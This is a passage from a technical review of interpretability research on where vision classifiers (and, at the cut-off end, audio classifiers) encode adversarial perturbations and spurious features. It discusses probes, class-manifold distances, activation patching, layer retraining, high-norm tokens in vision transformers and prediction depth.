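These results come from individual pictures. The "sphere" probe was also less accurate in early layers on clean images, so it could have missed an early change. Colour would be a better test, because the probe for "yellow" worked about equally well at every layer, but the attack would need a target that isn't yellow.

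### Distance to the correct class

The activations of a class's clean images tend to lie on or near a curved surface called the class manifold. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) measured how close the activations of attacked images stay to the manifold of their correct class. They used two small MNIST networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, and a larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

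For a 4 that an attack had turned into a 9, they searched for nearest neighbours only among the training images of 4s and 9s and computed the share that were 4s. They did this at each layer for four attacks, each of which limits a different quantity:

- the number of pixels changed
- the sum of the absolute changes
- the Euclidean length of the change (the Carlini-Wagner attack)
- the largest change to any pixel (PGD)

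In the first layers, attacked images usually had many neighbours from the correct class. The later layers differed by attack. Under Carlini-Wagner and the attack that limits the sum of changes, the correct class often kept its majority even near the last hidden layer. Under the attack that changes few pixels, the wrong class ended slightly ahead. PGD had the strongest effect. Almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers in the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, but only at the end in the convolutional MNIST network.

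Pócoš and colleagues emphasise the differences between the norms, but the attacks also differ in when they stop. PGD searches for the most damaging change within its budget. The other three search for the smallest change that works, or stop as soon as the label changes, so they leave the image just past the decision boundary, where it is likely to keep many neighbours from its own class. The length of the change doesn't explain the difference, because the few-pixel attack made longer changes than PGD on CIFAR-10, with an average Euclidean length of 2.19 compared with 1.46, and the order was the same in both MNIST networks.

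Fort and Lakshminarayanan's pattern isn't universal. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) also reports that nearest-neighbour accuracy on attacked inputs falls deeper in the network. Part of the disagreement may arise because a nearest-neighbour classifier is sensitive to movement in every direction, while a linear probe responds only to the directions it has learned. The networks also differ greatly in depth.

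Pócoš and colleagues' second measure allows for intermediate positions. For an activation x with nearest clean activations x₁, …, xₖ, they find the weighted average of these neighbours that is closest to x by minimising ‖Σ αᵢxᵢ − x‖, with all αᵢ at least 0 and summing to 1. Distances in layers of different sizes aren't comparable, so they blend the neighbours' original images using the same weights and measure how far the result is from each class in pixel space.

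By this measure, attacked images moved towards the wrong class gradually in the fully connected network and mostly in the last few hidden layers of the two convolutional networks. But the measure leaves out any part of an attacked activation that a mixture of clean activations can't reproduce, so an attack that pushed activations somewhere entirely new could look harmless.

Bečková (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks*, revisits these experiments and notes that some misclassified attacked images are still closer to their original class at the last hidden layer. She has no explanation for this. Part of the answer may be that the output layer compares scores rather than distances. Imagine a network that labels an image 8 whenever the first of two units exceeds 1. Clean 3s lie near (0, 0) and clean 8s near (2, 6). An attacked 3 at (1.2,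 0) is 1.2 away from the 3s and about 6 away from the 8s, but the network still labels it 8.

An attacked image can be closer to the 3s than to the 8s without lying among the 3s. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that, in pixel space, ordinary attacked images lie off the class manifold, at distances that clearly separate them from clean test images.

### What the disturbed activations contain

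A probe always outputs one of its classes, however unusual the activation. Siddiqui and Breuel found that they had to retrain early layers to make a network robust. They concluded that attacked images produce activations that clean images never produce, from the early layers onwards, rather than simply taking on the appearance of another class. This is compatible with the ResNet-152 result, because an activation can shift a lot without crossing a probe's boundary.

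In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) treated the whole network as a graph in which each unit connects to units in the next layer. The strength of a connection is |w · h|, where h is the first unit's activation for a given image and w is the weight between the two units. They added connections from strongest to weakest and recorded which groups of units became linked and when the groups merged. This is a form of persistent homology, the method Fay and colleagues applied to language models. The recorded connections form the image's activation structure.

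They then trained classifiers on the structures of clean images and tested them on attacked ones. For four small networks, two for MNIST and two for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the classifiers recovered the true class of 70% to 83% of the attacked images, all of which the networks had misclassified. On clean images, the classifiers were 80% to 89% accurate.

Gebhart and colleagues next examined the connections that an attack added to an image's structure. If the attack worked by activating the features of the target class, the added connections should match those of clean images from that class. They found no such match in the small networks or in a larger one trained on CIFAR-10, and concluded that an attack alters the original image's structure without building the target's. But their attacks, Carlini-Wagner and PGD with a stated budget of only 0.001, were very mild, and stronger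 ones might have added more of the target's structure.

One detailed case seems to suggest the opposite. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that finds, for a given image, a small set of units sufficient to preserve the network's prediction. A machine-learning expert used it to investigate why a ResNet-101 labelled an attacked picture of a panda as a guenon, a kind of monkey. He compared the sets of units for the clean panda, the attacked panda and a clean guenon, then worked backwards from the layers where the sets differed or converged.

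He found two faults. First, an early channel that normally detects boundaries between black and white failed to respond to the outline of the panda's ear, and a later channel that detects dark round shapes then missed the ear. Second, a channel that detects animals' eyes responded to a small patch in the top right corner, where there was no eye. A dark strip next to the patch, with lighter areas on either side, looked a little like a monkey's nose and cheeks. A later channel responded to the combination as if it were a monkey's face, which contributed to the wrong label.

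On this reading, the attacked panda did activate features of the wrong class. But most of the "face" was already in the clean picture, and the false eye seems to have changed the label. In the expert's other example, a cannon that the network labelled a racket, streaks on the ground resembled a racket's net, and the attack strengthened the network's response to them. Gebhart and colleagues looked for connections present only after the attack, so they could have missed connections that became stronger, and the two accounts may be less opposed than they seem.

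The panda example is one expert's interpretation of one picture. Cao and colleagues also checked how often the attacked image's units move steadily away from those of the original and toward those of the target through each of the last eight layers. Across 100 classes, they found this pattern in only about 4% of comparisons with the most similar target image. The criterion is strict, since a single layer out of order breaks the pattern, but the panda may not be typical. Confirming the role of the false eye would require suppressing the eye channel's response and checking whether the guenon label disappears.

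### Attacks aimed at the middle layers

A standard attack follows the gradient of the loss at the network's output. As long as the output is wrong, the attack doesn't need to change the class that a probe would decode from layer 20. If the probe still decodes the correct class there, that may only reflect what the attack was optimised to do, and may be weak evidence that the layer is robust.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments support this objection. Every probe they attacked directly fell to 0% accuracy, under the same 8/255 budget that had barely affected the middle layers when they attacked the output. *FDA* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion using feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from a layer's activations. After a form of PGD aimed at the output, the reconstructions closely resembled those from the clean image. After an attack designed to disrupt the activations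 themselves, much of the clean image's content had disappeared from the later layers.

However, an attack on one layer can substantially affect the others. *LAFEAT*, a study of attacks that exploit intermediate activations, attacked the 17th convolutional layer of a standard Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes. This disrupted the most active channels throughout the network and made the final answers wrong. The difference from the ResNet-152 result could be due to the Wide ResNet having far fewer layers or to the different attack. Either way, the separation between early, middle and late layers isn't a general property of convolutional networks.

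The original finding holds only in a weaker form, which is that a change designed to fool one part of the ResNet-152 doesn't automatically fool the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to use this as a defence by combining the predictions from different layers. They first subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtract from each class the highest score that any layer now gives it. Each class's final score is the third-highest of its results across layers, so one very confident layer can't decide the label alone. When they also gave the network copies of the image at several resolutions and combined several such networks, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was about 72%, without adversarial training.

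*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) reports that attacks adapted to this defence later reduced its robust accuracy to almost nothing. We would expect this if the middle layers had withstood earlier attacks only because those attacks didn't target them. But the defence also relied on random changes to the image, so its failure doesn't test the middle layers alone.

The objection also applies to detectors that look for a mismatch between layers. *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (2022) trains a classifier on each layer and uses the number of times the decoded class changes from one layer to the next as one sign of an attack. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues track an input's distance from reference points for the classes in every layer. Their detector worked well against attackers who didn't know about it, but they left attackers who try to evade it to future work.

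In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) represented the activations and connections of a ResNet-20 as a graph and trained a detector on graphs from clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. When trained and tested on one attack at a time, the detector was more than 96% accurate for each of the six attacks. They suggest that attacks disrupt the flow of information across the whole network. But the perturbation budget went up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255, and such a large change could be detectable at almost any layer. The detector also receives all the layers together, so its accuracy doesn't show where the disruption begins.

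## Retraining, patching and editing layers to test where the fault lies

Researchers can show that a network's answer depends on a particular layer by changing that layer and seeing the answer change. Activation distances and probes can't show this, because later layers may not use the movement that the distances measure or the information that the probes read.

What researchers learn from changing a layer depends on the kind of change. Retraining the layer tests whether different weights there could prevent the error. Copying an activation from a clean run into an attacked run tests whether undoing the disturbance in that one place is enough to correct the answer for one image.

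### Retraining some blocks and freezing the rest

Engineers often reuse the early layers of a trained image classifier for new tasks because they assume these layers detect general features such as edges, while the later layers set the boundaries between classes. If badly placed boundaries caused adversarial errors, retraining the later layers would fix the errors. Siddiqui and Breuel tested this on VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

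The researchers divided each network into six modules, at the points where it reduces the resolution of its activations, and trained the whole network on either clean or attacked images. Then they chose a cut-off point, reset all the weights on one side of it, and retrained that side while keeping the other fixed. They used attacked images to retrain networks first trained on clean ones, and vice versa.

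For CIFAR-10, Siddiqui and Breuel trained against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and tested against a 200-step attack. They plot robust accuracy as curves and treat the absolute values as unimportant, because they wanted to compare layers rather than build the best defence.

A standard network became robust only when the retraining included its early modules, and the gains levelled off after the third module. The reverse experiment is perhaps more convincing. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. The other four modules kept their weights from training on attacked images, so robust late layers evidently couldn't make up for ordinary early ones.

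Modules contain different numbers of layers, which could distort the comparison, so Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the experiment on ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain, but most of the robustness accumulated over several layers, and the gains flattened after the first seven of the 18. They also retrained every combination of modules to check whether an early and a late module worked especially well together. No such pairing stood out, and the median robust accuracy dropped whenever the initial modules had not trained on attacked images.

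The later modules mattered more on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels, than on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, where Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50, the middle modules were important too. They suggest that objects in larger images cover more pixels, so the network has to combine information from a wider area. They also point out that most of ResNet-50's weights are in its later modules, so the early ones may be too small to provide robustness alone.

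If module size matters, though, the test partly measures how much a block can learn. A block may be too small to repair a fault that arises inside it, or large enough to compensate for one elsewhere. The retraining also differed between datasets. On ImageNet, Siddiqui and Breuel used a single-step attack with a budget of 4/255 and no clean images, but on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette they mixed clean images into each batch. Their conclusion that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness fits the CIFAR-10 results much better than the ImageNet results.

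Siddiqui and Breuel also reset one layer at a time without retraining. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was very sensitive to resetting its early layers, more so than a standard one, which suggests that adversarial training had changed those layers considerably. In standard networks, resetting an early layer tended to increase robust accuracy. They take this as further evidence that the weakness lies in the early layers.

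Resetting a layer could raise robust accuracy by a few points just by breaking the network. A strong attack can push a standard network's accuracy to about zero, but a network so damaged that it labels every picture "cat" would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and no attack could lower that. Siddiqui and Breuel report that resets usually reduce clean accuracy a lot, so this may explain the increase. On ImageNet the damage was severe enough that they found the results hard to interpret.

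Their plots of activations suggest why early retraining works. They took 100 feature vectors from each of 1,000 images, each vector consisting of all the filters' outputs at one position, and projected them into two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. In a standard ResNet-50, there was a gap between the clean and attacked vectors, which is striking because many of the vectors must have come from background regions. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the two sets overlapped so closely that even their dense regions matched.

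Siddiqui and Breuel infer that the attacks that still fool a robust network turn one normal set of features into another, rather than producing abnormal ones. If so, a detector that looks for abnormal features would miss the attacks that adversarial training fails to stop. The inference is tentative because t-SNE can distort the distances between groups, although two other projection methods gave similar results.

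### Noise and filters between the layers

Researchers can also compare layers by disturbing them during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, add noise r to the activation of a hidden layer and choose it so as to raise the network's loss. For each batch of images they update the noise k times, using the rule

r ← (1 − η) · r + (ε/k) · g/‖g‖

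Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activation, ε sets the size of the noise, and η controls how quickly old noise fades. Ordinary training computes g anyway, so each update adds little computation. Training uses only clean images, and the network runs without the noise at test time.

Liu and colleagues varied which of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers received noise during training on CIFAR-10. The network was most robust when only the first four layers received noise. When they disturbed a single layer, the network was less robust the deeper that layer was. They also replaced the means and variances stored in a trained network's normalisation layers, one layer at a time, with those of an undefended network. This did the most harm in the early layers.

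Disturbing pairs of layers gave a less clear result. Layer 1 worked best with layer 4, but layer 7 worked best with layer 13, the last convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues attributed both results to the importance of shallow layers, but that can't explain why layer 7 worked better with layer 13 than with layers closer to the input.

They also show mathematically that the change in the network's output is at most a sum of terms, one for each layer's noise. Each term multiplies the noise by the weights of all the layers it passes through. Noise in layer 1 passes through the most layers, so they conclude that it has the greatest influence. But that holds only if the layers enlarge the noise, because if they shrank it, noise in the last layer would matter most.

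These layer comparisons used single-step FGSM attacks, and later tests by Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, VGG-16 kept 28.9% accuracy after training with hidden noise, compared with 41.4% after training on PGD images and 8.1% after training on FGSM images. Hidden noise preserved clean accuracy better than PGD training did (91.7% compared with 83.1%), so it may still be a useful compromise. It is unclear whether the first four layers would remain the best choice under PGD.

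In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the disturbances that attacks cause in a network's activations. They had noticed that attacks made the middle layers of a ResNet-50 respond in the wrong places. One channel responded mainly to meaningful parts of a clean picture of a digital clock, but it also responded across irrelevant areas of the attacked copy, which the network labelled a space heater.

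To suppress such responses, they inserted filtering blocks between layers. The best version replaces the activation xᵢ at each position i with a weighted average over all positions:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight f depends on how the activations at the two positions relate and is typically larger when they are similar, and C normalises the result. This averaging tends to preserve patterns that recur across the image and weaken isolated responses. The block then recombines the channels with a learned layer and adds the result to its original input, so the network can learn how much filtering to apply.

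Xie and colleagues put four of these blocks into a ResNet-152, at four different depths, and trained it on ImageNet pictures attacked with 30 steps of PGD and a limit of 16 out of 256 brightness levels. Adding the blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps. The extra weights don't seem to explain the gain, because blocks with the learned layer but no filter did worse than every filtering version, including several with the same number of weights.

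Most of the improvement from the filters looks like better classification in general, so it is less clear that they helped by removing the attack's disturbance. Adding them to the adversarially trained network also raised its accuracy on clean images, from 62.3% to 65.3%, nearly as large a gain as under attack. Accuracy under 10 steps of PGD was 84% of clean accuracy without the filters and 85% with them. Under 2,000 steps, the figures were 63% and 65%.

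Xie and colleagues stress that the blocks made no real difference to clean accuracy when the network trained on clean images, and take this as a sign that filtering is particularly suited to attacked images. That is plausible, since a network that trains on attacked images has to learn from noisier activations. They couldn't confirm it by measuring the noise, because adding a block changes the size of all the activations and makes the noise levels of two networks hard to compare. The experiment doesn't show what filtering would achieve by itself, since every network they attacked had undergone adversarial training. It also doesn't show which depth needs filtering, because they added blocks at four depths at once.

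### Copying clean activations into an attacked run

Activation patching changes activations within a single run of the network, without changing the weights. The researcher copies activations from the clean run into the attacked run, one component at a time, and records which ones restore the correct answer.

Suppose a three-layer network classifies digits as 3 or 8. Layer 1 has four units, each of which outputs 1 for a clean image of a 3 and 0.5 for its attacked copy. In layer 2, unit A adds up these four outputs, while unit B outputs 3 for both images. Layer 3 uses A as the score for the digit 3 and B as the score for the digit 8. For the clean image, A outputs 4 and B outputs 3, so the network correctly classifies it as a 3. For the attacked copy, A outputs 2 and B still outputs 3, so the network classifies it as an 8.

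Researchers usually measure how much a copy restores by looking at the gap d between the score of the true class and the score of the wrong one:

patch effect = (d_patched − d_attacked) / (d_clean − d_attacked)

A value of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. In the example, d is 1 for the clean image and −1 for the attacked one.

| Copied from the clean run | d after patching | Patch effect | Answer |
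|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| One unit of layer 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Three units of layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Unit A of layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unit B of layer 2 | −1 | 0 | 8 |

The attack did its damage in layer 1, where it was spread over four units, and copying any one of them was not enough to correct the answer. Unit A in layer 2 still adds up its inputs as before, but a search that copies one unit at a time would pick it out, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the fault lies in layer 2. If the same damage were spread evenly over 64 units, each copy would restore less than 2% of the gap.

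This matters for interpreting Rathi and Yu's course project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, which applied the method to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. They attacked 256 ImageNet pictures with ten steps of PGD, targeting a random wrong class for each, and the network misclassified every attacked picture. They then copied clean activations one filter at a time, treating each filter's whole output map as one component.

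In a typical case, copying the best filter restored about 21% of the gap, while copying the average filter restored 0.2%. Across all the pictures, the best filter's patch effect exceeded the average filter's by 0.20. The size of this difference is better evidence that one filter stands out than Rathi and Yu's significance test, which compares the best filter's effect with zero. The largest of thousands of values will nearly always be above zero, so the test adds little.

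The 256 pictures had 184 different best filters. When Rathi and Yu attacked a single picture towards 256 different classes, they found 54 different best filters, and when they attacked 256 pictures towards a single class, they found 87. The best filter therefore seems to depend on both the picture and the target class, and they found no general "adversarial" component to remove.

GoogLeNet has more than 50 convolutional layers, counting parallel layers separately, and 254 of the 256 best filters were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu conclude that the network processes clean and attacked pictures similarly in its early layers and that PGD exploits the later ones. The three-layer example shows why this doesn't follow. Late filters tend to respond to more specific content, so a single late filter can combine small amounts of damage from many early filters. To test the early layers fairly,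 Rathi and Yu would have had to copy groups of early filters and compare them with equally large groups of late ones.

They did search for groups, using an algorithm that starts with the full network and discards components whose copies have little effect. Most of the groups it found had two or three filters, almost always within the last 20 layers, and restored about 26% of the gap on average. In one case this was enough for the network to recognise a wooden spoon again, with 99.8% confidence, after the attack had made it classify the spoon as an ox. But the algorithm evaluates each filter individually before discarding it, so it too could miss early filters that matter only together.

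In another experiment, Rathi and Yu altered each attacked picture slightly until its best filter responded as it had to the clean picture. The network then classified 21.9% of the pictures correctly, up from none. They see this as evidence that a single activation contains enough information to undo an attack. However, some attacks are so fragile that almost any further change to the picture might break them. Matching a randomly chosen filter, or adding random noise of the same size, would have shown how much of the recovery was due to the filter they picked.

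### Tracing stray tokens in vision transformers

High-norm tokens, the stray activations of vision transformers, are easier to trace because they are large and recur across many images. Darcet and colleagues studied them mainly in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers and learns from images without labels. In that model, high-norm tokens had norms above 150, while most other tokens stayed below 100. They began to separate from the rest around layer 15. They appeared only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

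These high-norm tokens seem to serve a purpose. A linear classifier identified the type of aircraft in a picture with 79.1% accuracy from a single high-norm token, compared with 17.1% from a single ordinary token. A token's own position in the image was harder to recover from a high-norm token (22.8% accuracy) than from an ordinary one (41.7%). Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model uses the tokens of patches with little useful content to store information about the whole image. When they trained new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch, the high norms disappeared from the image tokens.

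This experiment showed that the model would use another storage place if it had one, but not which components put the information there. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for these components in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the high norms appeared just after the fully connected network in layer 6. Fewer than ten of that layer's neurons had consistently high activations at those tokens.

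Jiang and colleagues then selected the ten neurons in the preceding layers that were, on average, most active where high-norm tokens would appear. To move a high-norm token, they copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm appeared at the chosen patch and vanished from the others. They could also arrange several high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

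Two controls make this persuasive. Jiang and colleagues did the same with randomly chosen neurons and saw little effect, even when they gave those neurons the high activations of the ones they had identified. So the result depends on which neurons carry the activation, not just on its size. Jiang and colleagues also found a similar mechanism in the 24-layer version of DINOv2, where the high norms appeared at layer 17.

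The same edit can move the high norms out of the image tokens and into an extra blank token. On a standard test of finding objects without labels, this raised DINOv2's score from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. But setting the neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having high norms in some token, even though they cause problems in the image tokens.

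In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues checked Darcet and colleagues' claims on more architectures. They confirmed most of the claims for the largest DINOv2 but found high-norm tokens in small models too. The small version of OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version. They also found patches that drew unusually strong attention without having a high norm.

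What the tokens store also varied. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify an ImageNet picture from one token:

| Model | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |

Swin and PVT process an image at several resolutions, merging patches along the way. The pattern is weak in one and reversed in the other. In PVT-b2, a linear classifier could recover the position of a high-norm token every time, perhaps because these tokens always occur in the same few places. The comparison is limited because Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the top 2% of norms in each model as high, so every model has high-norm tokens, even the small DINOv2, whose norms look normal. This probably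 explains why the small DINOv2's two figures are so close.

None of this establishes a link with adversarial robustness. The main experiments in all three studies measure classification, object finding and similar tasks, and none tests small pixel perturbations such as those of PGD. Jiang and colleagues tested a different kind of attack, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and CLIP reads the word instead of recognising the object. They located the writing with text-recognition software and moved the high-norm tokens onto it, which reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%.

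The tokens helped here because they erase the local content of the patches they occupy. Painting over the writing with a uniform colour worked just as well, with a success rate of 7.6%. The test confirms that the edit controls which image content the model can use, but it is not evidence that high-norm tokens make a model vulnerable or that removing them would protect it. Running the same PGD attack on a model before and after moving its high-norm tokens into an extra token, and recomputing the attack each time, could test this.

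### Early layers or the final layers

Siddiqui and Breuel had to retrain early layers to make a network robust, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when they attacked a ResNet-152, the class their probes decoded changed only in the very last layers. These findings can both be right, because retraining shows which layers training must change to prevent errors, while the probes show where the decoded class changes under one particular attack.

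In the earlier two-unit example, suppose units A and B are the output of the early layers, with values (1, 1) for a clean 3 and (−1, −1) for a clean 8. The late layers use only B, so they misclassify a 3 that an attack has moved to (1, −1). A probe on A still indicates a 3, so the error seems to arise only in the late layers. The attacker can shift either unit by 2, but not both by that much at once.

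Retraining the late layers on attacked images while keeping the early ones fixed does not stop the attack. If the late layers switch to unit A, the attacker shifts A instead. No other rule will do better, because the attacker can reach the same two points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), from either a 3 or an 8. Whatever answer the late layers give at those points will be wrong for one of the digits.

Suppose retraining the early layers limits the attacker to shifting a unit by 0.5. The attacker can then lower unit B for a 3 only to 0.5, and the original late layers still output 3. Retraining therefore works on the early layers but not on the late ones, although the true class could still be read from the early layers' output under the original attack.

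Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their middle-layer probes directly, and every attack succeeded, which fits this explanation. New late layers that use the same activations would face direct attacks too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the probes were linear and trained only on clean images, so adversarially retrained late layers might be more robust. The two studies also used different networks. Running both tests on one ResNet-152 would show whether its middle layers, which seem almost unaffected when an attacker targets the output, must also change before the network can become robust.

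## Finding where a network encodes learned spurious features

Researchers can't isolate a learned spurious feature by subtracting a clean copy of the image, as they can with an attack, because an ordinary photograph of a cow on grass has no such copy. The network learned to use the grass because doing so lowered its training loss, and on most pictures the activations that respond to grass help it find the right answer.

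Researchers need another comparison. They can compare images where the spurious feature agrees with the label to images where it doesn't, or train a second network on data without the feature. They can also look for signs that a network reached its answer too easily.

### Prediction depth

A patch of green is simpler than the shape of a cow, so a network may need fewer layers to detect it. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced prediction depth, a measure of how many layers a network needs to reach its answer. They apply a nearest-neighbour classifier with 30 neighbours at every layer, including the input pixels and the final output. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the classifier's label always matches the network's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

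Suppose a four-layer network distinguishes cows from camels, and we use three neighbours instead of 30. The network labels both of the following pictures "cow".

| Layer | Cow on grass: neighbours that are cows | Cow on sand: neighbours that are cows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The cow on grass has a majority of cow neighbours from layer 1 onwards, so its prediction depth is 1. The cow on sand first has a majority at layer 2 but loses it at layer 3, so its prediction depth is 4.

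Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depth was consistent between training runs and between similar architectures. Average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST and highest for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They also found that predictions settled in early layers were more likely to be correct.

### Early answers as a warning sign

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) suspect a spurious feature when a network settles on its prediction in an early layer. They added a white patch to images from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, with a different patch position for each class. A VGG-16 trained on the patched images had an average prediction depth of 1.06, compared with 5.25 for one trained on the originals. The network trained with patches was about 8% accurate on characters without them, slightly worse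 than guessing.

This is compatible with Baldock and colleagues' finding that early answers are usually correct. Their test images came from the same datasets as their training images, so any shortcut that worked in training would usually have worked in testing too.

Murali and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish cows from birds, using training pictures of which 90% showed cows on grass or birds on water. Many of the network's answers settled at layer 1. It was right on 97.2% of the training pictures but only 59.9% of test pictures with the backgrounds swapped. When they balanced the backgrounds in the training data, the answers settled later and accuracy on the swapped pictures rose to 80.2%. This change is better evidence than the low depth alone, because it shows that depth responds to the correlation between animal and background.

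They found similar early peaks in a 121-layer DenseNet trained on chest X-rays. In two of the datasets, most or all of the diseased patients' images came from different sources than the healthy patients' images, so the network could separate the two groups by marks specific to each source. Heatmaps of the image regions behind the early answers highlighted areas outside the lungs, although the diseases, pneumonia and Covid-19, mainly affect the lungs.

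A third X-ray dataset had a naturally occurring spurious feature, the chest drain. Doctors insert one to treat a collapsed lung, so drains appear in many X-rays of patients with the condition. Murali and colleagues measured how well the network separated these patients from healthy ones using AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without, and the average prediction depths were 53 and 75. The two groups of patients may also differ in severity, so the drain may not fully explain these differences.

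Two early peaks, at layers 4 and 40, appeared after the first pass through the training data and hardly changed afterwards. A third peak, at layer 88, kept growing as the network learned the harder images. In the other datasets with spurious features, the early peak was visible by the second pass. A developer could therefore notice the problem long before training finishes, while the accuracy figures still look good.

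An early peak can come from either a spurious feature or an easy task. Ordinary MNIST digits, for example, have an average depth of 2.2. The peaks in the X-ray networks are suspicious only because radiologists find the same diagnoses hard, and someone still has to inspect the images to find out which features the network is using.

It's also unclear how much prediction depth can tell us about where a network encodes a spurious feature. Murali and colleagues repeated the KMNIST comparison with a group of linear classifiers trained directly on the images, using the uncertainty of their predictions to measure difficulty. From easiest to hardest, the order was again patched KMNIST, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, original KMNIST and CIFAR-10. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, so the order must largely reflect how easy each dataset is. Prediction depth may therefore be good for detecting spurious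 features without showing which layer's weights are responsible.

### Which spurious features do harm

Murali and colleagues argue that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the core features, which are part of what the label means. They tested this on pictures made of two halves, using two classes from each of several datasets. The bottom half was the core feature, and the top half was a spurious feature that matched the label in every training picture. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top half and measured accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing.

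| Spurious half (average depth) | Core half (average depth) | Accuracy with spurious half blank |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.8% |

The last row is less clear-cut because accuracy varied widely between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues explain that the two halves were so close in difficulty that some runs learned one half and others learned the other half.

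How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the architecture. In their example, even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. A fully connected network learns to use the patch, but a network that processes pieces of the image without regard to their position can't, so the patch doesn't harm it.

Blanking out the spurious half is a lenient test. It shows that the network can classify pictures without the feature, but not what happens when the feature matches the wrong class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested both cases on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A ResNet-50 trained on a version with no exceptions to this pattern had an accuracy of about 94%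 on its worst group of pictures when the backgrounds were plain grey. With the original backgrounds, including mismatched ones, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%.

That network would have passed the blanking test even though the background badly misleads it. Murali and colleagues' results support the claim that easy spurious features can stop a network from using the core features. Murali and colleagues would also need to test mismatched halves to show that harder spurious features are harmless.

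### Background sound, stage by stage

In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) tested for a spurious feature at each stage of a network. They mixed recordings of sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner, with the background 8 decibels quieter, and selected 16,378 of the mixtures. A classifier received one or five labelled examples of each new class and then classified further recordings. In the matched condition, each class had the same backgrounds in the examples and the test recordings. In the shifted condition, the backgrounds no longer identified the class.

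The difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much the classifier depends on the background. Abu Ayoub and colleagues applied four classifiers to the activations of two convolutional networks. The prototype classifier picks the class whose average activation is closest. The linear classifier learns a weight for each unit, the cosine classifier compares only angles, and DN4 compares many local pieces of the recording. With five examples per class, the gaps for a ResNet-12 were as follows, in percentage points:

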